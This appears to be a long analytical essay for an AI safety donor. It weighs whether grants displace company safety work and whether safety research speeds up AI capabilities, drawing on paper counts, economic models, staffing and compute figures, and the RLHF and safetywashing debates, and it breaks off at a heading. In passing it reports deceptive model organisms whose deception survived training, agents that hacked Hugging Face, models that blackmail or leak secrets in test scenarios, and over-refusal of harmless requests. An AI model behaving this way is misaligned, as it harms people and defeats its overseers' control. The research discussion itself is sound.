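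Badly aimed rules can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, as a hospital supplier might adapt a language model to answer patients' questions. Weak rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. This could happen, for example, if the creator does less safety work because it expects the specialist to do more. Stronger rules on both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. This result comes from a model, not observed laws, but the donor could still usefully ask an advocacy group whether its proposed rule covers the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

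Supporters of the uneven-adoption argument accept much of this. They want more money for lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets, and they hope researchers and policymakers will design safety standards together. For the donor, a research project is therefore more valuable if a regulator could require companies to use its results. A law could require an outside test for bioweapons knowledge that takes a day and gives the same result in any laboratory, but probably not a test that only its inventors can run. The careful companies might be the only ones to use the latter.

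## How much safety work companies do without outside money

A donor can't observe displacement directly, because she can't see what happens both with and without her grant. She can find out what companies publish, what they gain from each kind of research, and how many people and chips they assign to safety. This evidence suggests that companies will do much of the work on reliable products without outside money and far less of the work on theory, but it is too limited to estimate a percentage for either.

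### Eighty papers from three companies

In September 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams finished *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which counts papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that could help developers avoid large-scale accidents or misuse. It covers January 2022 to July 2024 and includes a paper if a company had put it on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 papers, assigned each to the approach that fitted it best, and predicted how companies' incentives to pursue each approach would change.

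| Approach | Papers | Prediction for company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgements, including judgements of work that is hard to check | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability: translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
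| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 | Some increase |
| Honest AI: getting models to report what they believe | 3 | Some increase |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some increase |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Some increase |
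| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | No strong increase |
| Model organisms: models that researchers misalign on purpose | 1 | No strong increase |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | No strong increase |

Delaney and colleagues based the predictions on three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. They left out the values of leaders and employees, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

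Human feedback has the clearest commercial value because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult users and much better at working out what they want. But the 31 papers also include speculative methods such as "debate", in which two copies of an AI argue and a person decides which is right. Debate might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on methods that are nearly ready, because these bring returns sooner and more reliably. A grant for debate may therefore displace much less company work than a grant for better chatbot training, even though both belong to the approach with the most papers.

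Profit explains companies' interpretability research less well. Few customers notice this work, although it impresses researchers whom companies want to hire. It may also help companies obey laws that require explanations of automated decisions, but they might worry that progress would encourage such laws. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may be because of its history and values. If so, displacement in this field depends heavily on one company's priorities.

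Robustness lets companies sell AI for surgery, driving and other uses where mistakes can do serious harm. The ten papers probably understate how much robustness research companies do, because publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it. Companies also have reason to hide any research that gives them an advantage over rivals. A large number of papers is therefore good evidence that companies are working on a problem, but a small number is only weak evidence that they aren't.

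Governments increasingly require tests for dangerous abilities, and companies may prefer to design these tests themselves. They could choose tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Hiring an outside firm to design the tests only partly solves this, since the firm may win more contracts by writing easier ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore think it might be valuable for governments and philanthropists to support evaluations however much companies spend on them.

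### The three gaps they expected

Researchers who build a model organism might train a small model to deceive people and then check whether safety methods remove the deception. In one such experiment, the deception generally survived. Companies have reasons to avoid this work. A deliberately deceptive model could frighten the public or persuade legislators to regulate, and a court is more likely to find a company negligent if there is evidence that the company knew its product might be unsafe. Yet Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach, and Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue despite these incentives.

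Multi-agent safety concerns harm that no single system causes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs interacted unpredictably, and the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars. When several companies' systems contribute to an accident, it is hard to decide who should pay, so each company has less reason to prevent it. The search's count of zero company papers on this topic is misleading, because it missed relevant work. For instance, it missed papers whose first author worked elsewhere or whose title lacked the right keywords. DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests for behaviour such as cooperation between agents. Companies also have a growing commercial reason to study the problem, because customers will want agents that can work with other agents.

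Safety by design includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below some threshold. Companies have little reason to pay for this work while their existing methods keep producing better products. But the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was already spending £59 million on it, so a donor who funds it might displace public money even if she displaces no company money.

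The donor's alignment theory is closer to agent foundations, another branch of safety by design, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely. MIRI was long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, but it had moved away from the field by 2024 because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Low displacement here may therefore partly reflect the doubts of people who know the field well.

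Control was also missing from the companies' papers, but Delaney and colleagues did not expect this to last. They thought companies would be more likely to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising. If a donor funded that research and it persuaded several companies to work on control, she might later see their work and wrongly conclude that her money had been unnecessary.

These predictions date from 2024, so before relying on them a donor should check what companies have published since. She would have to sort the newer papers by approach, include those whose later authors work at the companies, and find out when each project began. If a company started a large programme on model organisms before outside money arrived, further grants would probably displace some of its work. The field would look neglected if companies still published almost nothing after outsiders had obtained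 good results.

Finke's later count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were about safety. It doesn't divide safety research into approaches, so it can't test the predictions. Up to 2025, safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. One reader pointed out that the count left out a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, which may explain some of the fall.

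Another reader objected that companies rarely publish work that makes frontier models more capable. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 10 of the capabilities projects. Half of its publications will be about safety, although safety is only a tenth of its research.

### How companies replace each other's safety work

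Publications show what companies have done, but a donor also needs to know how they would respond to her grant. Tsoy's model, which implied earlier that a gift of training data can replace a firm's own, also shows how companies replace each other's safety work. The provider of the language model and the firms that build on it, such as the travel agencies, act in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
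2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone maximises profit at each step and anticipates the steps that follow. If an agency's chatbot causes an accident, the agency's reputation suffers and it pays any penalty. The provider pays nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

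An agency's own data suit its task better than the provider's do. Tsoy represents this with the formula:

> N = k + n^ρ

Here N is again the effective amount of safety data, k is the number of examples the agency collects, and n is the number the provider uses. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the provider's data are more useful for the agency's task. If the agency wants a total of T, it collects:

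> k = T − n^ρ

The agency collects nothing if the provider has already supplied the equivalent of T or more. Suppose T is 10,000 and ρ is ½. If the provider trains on 1 million examples, they are worth 1,000 of the agency's, so the agency adds 9,000. If the provider uses 4 million, they are worth 2,000, so the agency adds 8,000. Quadrupling the provider's safety training doesn't make the chatbot safer, because the total is still 10,000. The chatbot becomes safer only if the provider uses more than 100 million examples.

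The provider may still do some training at lower levels, because its examples save every agency the cost of collecting its own, and it can charge for part of the saving. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and the provider's bargaining power lets it keep half the gains. With ρ at ½, it will use only a quarter as many examples as would maximise the combined profits of everyone involved. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains separately.

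While the agencies are still collecting data, this underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make their chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. Once the agencies have stopped, the provider alone determines how safe the chatbots are, and underinvestment can mean more accidents. Somebody who wants safer chatbots should make safety training cheaper for the agencies if they are still investing, and subsidise the provider if they have stopped.

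In this model, making the provider share the agencies' existing liability would not change safety, because the provider would charge the agencies more. Giving the provider additional liability would increase safety training if training can prevent most of the relevant accidents. Otherwise, it could reduce training by making the whole business less profitable.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, and its assumptions make it hard to extend to them. He assumes that everyday errors such as toxic replies, unqualified advice and help with misconduct become steadily rarer as safety data accumulate, and that their cost grows in proportion to sales. An AI system that escapes once and harms millions of people who were never customers fits neither assumption. Tsoy's model is therefore a reason to expect high displacement only in everyday product safety. Even there, he derives the displacement from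 assumptions about profit, not from measurements of company budgets.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does include catastrophe in its model of a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. More computing power for safety can come from customers, which does not delay new capabilities, or from capabilities research, which delays them and gives safety researchers more time.

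In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety work early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. The 75% and 25% are assumptions, and the size of the reductions depends on how much safety researchers benefit from extra computing power.

In Gan's model a regulator makes the choice, so the model doesn't predict what a company would do by itself. It does help explain the harm displacement might do. If a gift leads a company to move computing power from safety to serving customers, new capabilities should arrive at the same time as they would have without the gift. If the company moves it to capabilities research, the gift also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

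### Staff and computing power inside the companies

Companies publish little about how many people they employ on safety. When four of them declined to give figures, the columnist Parmy Olson turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

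Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting people who align models with human values, keep AI tools secure, or try to prevent chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted temporary fellows and some outsiders who report bugs for a reward. The estimate could be too high for a donor who cares only about catastrophe, but it could also miss employees whose online profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but didn't supply better numbers. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

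For comparison, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, including company teams. Subtracting the 373 from this total would not show how many researchers worked outside these companies, because the 373 include people who work on security or users' mental health.

Staff numbers can also change quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after already moving dozens. If Glass.ai's figure of 119 was roughly right in March, these moves would have about doubled it. A donor may need a year to recruit a team of ten, which a company can assemble in a week by moving its own engineers. So she should ask what companies could start doing during her grant, as well as what they do now.

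A company's safety teams can grow and still become a smaller share of its staff if other teams grow faster. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic over a year, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. This suggests that both companies were expanding their sales teams especially fast, though job advertisements don't show how many people a company hires or already employs.

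Computing power is another measure of effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026. Research led by AI systems used about 12%. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead reports that 6% to 12% of computing resources go to safety monitoring. EconoTimes' account is more specific because it gives a separate use for each percentage, but a donor should check Anthropic's own definitions before relying on either account.

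The 6% covers one week and comes from the company itself. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. Even an accurate figure would poorly measure some kinds of safety work, since a mathematician can work on alignment theory for a year with only a laptop, while a large training experiment might use thousands of chips for a week.

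According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, that its new monitoring increased its computing needs by about a fifth. This figure measures the extra computing used to run monitors, and a company can run them constantly without employing anyone to study why its agents misbehave. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety work as Anthropic.

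A company can spend more on safety than most donors could, even if safety is a small share of its budget. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of serving customers, so we can't take 6% of the whole amount. But if a quarter of it, $2.5 billion, paid for research and development, safety's 6% would be $150 million in three months, or 15 times the donor's whole grant.

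She can learn little about any one project from such totals. If 100 people at a company protect its products from attack and only two study how its agents might collude, a grant for five more researchers would add 5% to the staff working on attacks but more than triple the staff working on collusion. She could tell which case applied only if the company reported its safety staff and budget by topic.

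### Turning the evidence into an estimate

Since companies don't report these breakdowns, the donor has to guess how likely somebody else is to do the work, and how soon. Suppose a defence against prompt injection will be useful for 36 months before attackers find a way around it. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a company would produce an equally good one six months later, and a 20% chance that nobody would. Her grant then adds:

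> 0.8 × 6 months + 0.2 × 36 months = 12 months of protection

That is a third of the 36 months, so displacement is effectively 67%. Now suppose a project on model organisms would also be useful for 36 months, but there is only a 30% chance that a company would do it, and the company would do it a year later. The grant adds 28.8 months, so displacement is 20%. These probabilities are invented, but writing them down shows what evidence would change the answer. For example, if the donor learned that three companies already had prototypes of the defence, she might raise the 80% to 95%, and the grant would add only 7.5 months.

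The ratings below are judgements from the evidence so far, and they concern only displacement.

| Kind of work | Likely displacement | Evidence | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection defences and everyday reliability | High | Customers want it, and in Tsoy's model firms do less safety training when others supply more | Company budgets before and after outsiders publish a good defence |
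| Training on human feedback | High for methods in use, lower for speculative ones such as debate | 31 papers by July 2024, and companies prefer quick returns | Staff working on methods that no product uses yet |
| Interpretability | Medium to high | 19 papers, but Anthropic wrote most of them | Staff and budgets at each company over several years |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | High for basic tests, low for independent checks | Nine papers, and companies may gain from easy tests | Results of company and outside tests on the same models |
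| Monitoring a company's own agents | High | OpenAI's extra computing costs and Anthropic's staff moves | Spending on new monitoring methods, separate from the cost of running monitors |
| Model organisms | Low to medium | One paper and several commercial deterrents, but Anthropic pioneered the approach | Company papers since July 2024, with the date each project began |
| Multi-agent safety | Uncertain | Delaney and colleagues counted no papers, but their search missed relevant DeepMind work | A new count that includes every author's employer and unpublished projects |
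| Safety by design, including alignment theory | Low for companies, higher for proofs that governments fund | Two papers, and £59 million of British public money for proofs | Public and charitable grants by topic |
| Verification and advocacy for stricter rules | Low | Few customers would pay for either, but the 2024 count did not cover them | Company staff, grants and lobbying budgets by topic |

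## How far safety research has speeded up AI

Displacement limits the harm a project can do as well as the good. If other people would have found the same training method six months later, finding it first brought AI forward by at most six months. The real figure is probably much smaller, since one method is only a small part of what developers need. So to estimate capability spillover, we again have to guess what companies would have built without the research. People who know the details of the most disputed case make very different guesses.

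### Learning from human feedback

That case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers begin with a language model that can already write fluent text. People compare two of its answers to the same request and pick the better one. The engineers then train a second model to predict which answers people will pick, and adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Before this training, a model given a question may just continue the text with more questions. Afterwards it is much more likely to answer.

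In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, then train it to take the actions they judged best. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always evaluate consequences, and because a system might behave well only until it had a chance to do serious damage. But it was hard to study remedies before anyone had made the method work, and most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. OpenAI finished its first such project with language models in 2019, and later used the method in ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

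One critic told Christiano that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The critic thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano gave RLHF much less credit. OpenAI had considerably improved the underlying model since GPT-3, designed ChatGPT for conversation, and made it easy to try at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. He thought a model that simply imitated examples of good conversations would have caused almost as much excitement. In comparisons he had seen between an OpenAI model tuned by imitation and one tuned by RLHF, the differences were real but modest.

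Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users called Sydney, soon provided some evidence against Christiano. It became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. If so, the comparisons Christiano had seen were misleading, since a large company may care less about a chatbot's average answer than about its worst ones, which the press reports. But Sydney also repeated itself a lot, and earlier models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single chatbot whose training outsiders had to guess at.

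Christiano and his critic disagreed less about the size of the extra investment than about its effect. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending, so an extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted for only one year. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had an effect of one to four weeks.

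The critic guessed a speed-up of 8 to 16 weeks, partly because investors drawn in by ChatGPT would fund work aimed directly at AGI. They thought this work might speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI spending. They also saw a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would make a much larger difference. Another reader thought the figures for total investment were far too high. If the true total was $100 billion, the same $10 billion would be a tenth of it, and Christiano's conversion would give four or five weeks.

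Both estimates depend heavily on what would have happened otherwise. Christiano expected people to notice the progress in language models by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If so, ChatGPT brought much of the investment forward by a few months. He was also sure that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. The critic wanted an example from a company with no ties to Christiano's colleagues, but such examples are hard to find. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had started the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, had moved to DeepMind.

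Christiano also guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He has an interest in giving a low number, although he admitted that there was room for debate. He added that a delay would have been worth less than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly.

The benefits of starting early may also have been smaller than he hoped. He had wanted to move on from RLHF to methods such as debate, but he later said these methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have waited for those models and worked on something else in the meantime.

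### An estimate for the whole field

RLHF may be an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to the average safety project. Christiano has suggested a rough calculation for the whole field, which uses three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guesses 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly we define safety.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore spillover, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
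- C is how bad a month of faster capabilities is, compared with how good a month of faster safety research is. He guesses 10.

Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, who would produce one month of capabilities progress every month if they all worked on capabilities. If 1,000 of them work on safety instead, A is 10%. These 1,000 could have contributed a tenth of a month of capabilities progress. Since B is 10%, their spillover contributes a tenth of that, which is a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. Because C is 10, those seven hours do as much harm as a tenth of a month of safety research does good. But the 1,000 researchers have produced a whole month of safety research, so the spillover has cost them 10% of its value. In general:

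> cost of spillover ÷ value of safety research = A × B × C

With A at 1%, the answer is 1%. The same spillover becomes harder to justify as safety research becomes less neglected, because each researcher still causes as much spillover but contributes a smaller share of the month's safety progress when the field is larger.

C is well above 1 because when AI arrives a month sooner, people lose a month of writing laws, securing data centres and getting used to weaker systems, as well as a month of safety research. If ten kinds of preparation are equally valuable, C is 10. Christiano thinks C used to be much lower, because hardly anybody was preparing, and that it will rise as the world pays more attention. Soares would put C higher for any research that adding people can't speed up.

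The argument about ChatGPT also matters more if C is larger. If C is 10, two weeks of acceleration cancel out the benefit of 20 weeks of work by the whole safety field, and the critic's 16 weeks would cancel out 160 weeks, or about three years. If C was only 1 at the time, as it may have been when Christiano started, the same 16 weeks would cancel out only 16 weeks of the field's work.

Christiano thinks most of the disagreement is about B. It seems to him that many people in AI safety assume B is about 100%, and that some assume 1,000% for the best alignment research. A value above 100% means safety researchers speed up capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. This could happen if they have ideas that capabilities researchers aren't looking for.

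In the table below, C stays at 10. The middle column uses the best available figure for current staffing, from Glass.ai, which found that safety staff made up a little over 3% of employees at four frontier developers.

| B | A = 1% | A = 3% (current staffing) | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 300% | 1,000% |

If B is 100%, the spillover cancels the whole value of the research, and if B is higher, the research does more harm than good. So a donor choosing between projects can almost ignore spillover if B is 10%, but should ask about it before anything else if B is 1,000%.

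The 3% is probably too low, because it is a share of all employees, many of whom sell products or manage offices. If Anthropic has since doubled its safety staff, the share rises to about 4.5%. The separate count of about 620 technical safety researchers would be more useful alongside a count of all AI researchers, because 620 is 10% of 6,200 people but 1% of 62,000.

Christiano's own estimate is about 1%, the lowest figure in the table. He thinks capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer. The rest comes from things like better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers, and safety researchers contribute little to these. He also guesses that giving up the 30% of safety topics that cause spillover would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety research by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining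 topics and get in each other's way.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the research makes AI safer. If it doesn't, any spillover is too much, but a donor should reject the project anyway because it is useless. The model also counts people, which will mean less as AI systems do more of the research. And it uses averages, but a donor chooses particular projects, a few of which may cause most of the spillover.

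The model also seems to conflict with Christiano's guess about ChatGPT. A × B is between 0.1% and 1%, so the whole safety field would bring AI forward by two days to two and a half weeks over five years. Yet he guesses that the release of ChatGPT alone brought it forward by one to four weeks. The two can both be true, because the model includes only what researchers contribute to research, whereas ChatGPT sped up AI mainly by attracting investment and competitors. But if safety research caused some of that investment, 10% is too low for B.

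### What safety tests measure

Test scores provide data rather than guesses, although on a different question. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, who wants researchers to avoid spillover, examined how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare models, and "safetywashing" means presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

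They gave each model a capability score in three steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most.

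> capability score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on benchmark 12)

The weights w₁ to w₁₂ come from the third step. The single score they produce captured about 71% of the variation in the results. One of the largest models, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85, while a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safety scores set up so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

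| Safety benchmark | What a model needs for a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 78% |
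| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

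About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. It was hard to predict reliably which ones would, because there were plausible arguments both ways. For example, scores on tests of ethical knowledge rose with capability, while scores on tests of ethical behaviour fell.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Across real models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A developer could therefore use it to present an ordinary gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

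### Why correlation is not acceleration

These correlations show that more capable models do better on certain tests. They don't show that the people who wrote the tests, or who try to raise the scores, made any model more capable, so they don't establish that half of safety research is really capabilities research. The amount of computing power used to train a model predicts its ETHICS score just as well as the capability score does, at 82%. Developers can apparently raise that score by training larger models, without any help from safety researchers.

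This makes the study better evidence about displacement than about acceleration. If a score will rise anyway as models improve, a grant to raise it achieves little. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models get larger.

A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. Models that resisted jailbreaks better did not tend to have higher capability scores, but better resistance might persuade a company to release a model it had been holding back, and the revenue could pay for a larger one. To find out whether a method makes AI more capable, researchers would have to apply it to one of two identical models and then compare them. To find out whether it speeds up the whole field, they would also need to know how many developers adopted it and what those developers would have used instead.

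Later studies have tested more models and found a similar but less consistent pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on capability tests than to scores on other tests of the same kind, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

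A bias test can measure reasoning. In one benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on this benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

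Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but Desai and colleagues could, however, clearly separate this tendency to refuse from capability. They also found that tests sometimes agree because they share a format. Benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did. So some of the correlation between a safety test and a capability test may come from how researchers score them.

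*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents. Models that knew more, according to two standard knowledge tests, tended to complete more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail somebody or leak secrets. That correlation was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40, but the uncertainty was too large to say whether it had really weakened. In another comparison, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but this disappeared when there were 18 models. Correlations from a few dozen models can easily mislead, and this applies to the 2024 study too.

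Other recent results also suggest that capability helps with safety in some ways but does not guarantee it. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents plan long tasks on a computer, reports that models which follow instructions better generally make safer plans, but that some models still acted on unchecked assumptions or let a malicious user steer them. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked the leading models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly every test of general capability but was behind other frontier models on safety, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less capable and ranked safest. A developer's choices can evidently make a difference to safety at a given level of capability, though a different set of tests might have produced a different ranking.

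None of these studies measures acceleration, so they can't tell us whether B is 10% or 1,000%.

### People who started or joined AI companies

Christiano thinks the best argument that safety-minded people did harm is that some of them helped to train language models. He considers RLHF a side issue. Other critics would add the founding of AI companies. Ten years ago, people who worried about AGI were a tiny share of machine learning researchers but a large share of the few who took AGI seriously. Some of them helped to start or staff OpenAI, and several left it to found Anthropic. One critic argues that these two companies account for so much of the past decade's progress that any estimate of how much safety-minded people speeded up AI will be far too low if it leaves out the companies' founding.

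The critic's explanation is that people who think independently about advanced AI can often see what to build next. Anthropic began far behind its rivals, and the critic believes it caught up partly because its staff took seriously the idea that AI could help improve itself. This is plausible but hard to check, since Anthropic also had experienced engineers and a lot of money.

A few founders could change the average for the whole field. Suppose 990 of 1,000 safety researchers have a B of 10%, while the other ten help start a frontier developer and each speed up capabilities 100 times as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher. The average B is then about 110%. If A is 10% and C is 10, the 1,000 researchers together do slightly more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but they show that a survey of ordinary safety projects could miss most of the effect.

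In 2023 another critic estimated that Anthropic's existence had, over the previous nine months, brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because competition led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. A defender of careful AI companies replied that releasing a product four months earlier does not bring AGI forward by four months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would still have been working on GPT-4, which would have impressed investors just as much when it came out. Politicians would also have started paying attention later.

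The critic answered that such effects compound, because an earlier product attracts money and talent that help produce the next one earlier. Whether this is right depends on how investors behave. If they respond mainly to how good the best AI is, ChatGPT's release date mattered little once GPT-4 was out. If they need time to react after the first big surprise, an earlier surprise leads them to invest earlier. The defender thought investors fell somewhere between these two cases, which seems reasonable, and in that case the effect was probably well below three months.

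We also don't know what the founders' rivals would have done without them. Google might have developed language models more slowly with less competition, or the same engineers might have built them at Google. The effect was probably largest early on. Now that most AI companies openly aim for AGI, one more person who takes the idea seriously adds much less than one did in 2015. The donor can therefore learn little from this history about the spillover from a new grant for alignment theory. The history is more relevant to a training programme for young researchers, because some of them may later take jobs in capabilities research.

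### Tests that show developers what to build

Evaluation results can help developers as well as regulators. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as an implicit competition, because it gives everyone the same way to tell which model is better. Developers then put money and staff into winning.

GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a good example. It was written so that safety researchers could practise getting reliable answers from an AI that knows more than its supervisors do. But a model can get a good score simply by knowing more science. By 2026 GPQA had become a standard measure of capability, and Wang and colleagues were using it as one of their two measures of general knowledge.

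An evaluation can give engineers tasks to imitate and help a developer find out sooner which of two training methods works better. A graph of rapidly rising scores may also convince investors that the next model will be worth funding. One critic believes that METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, speeds up AI more than its staff realise. The critic did not estimate how much faster AI advances as a result, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

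The typical effect is probably small. Developers already have hundreds of benchmarks and can write their own, so they learn little from one more test of programming skill. A test is more likely to speed up AI if it measures something valuable that nobody could measure before, such as whether an agent can manage a project for a month. Unfortunately, a government that wants early warning needs this kind of test. Its writers can reduce the spillover by keeping the tasks secret, so that a developer learns its score but can't train on the questions. However, a published score can still attract investment.

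Some evaluations encourage developers to make models less capable. On WMDP, a developer improves its safety score by removing knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon. A test like this could delay a release if a regulator required a good score.

### What would settle the size of the effect

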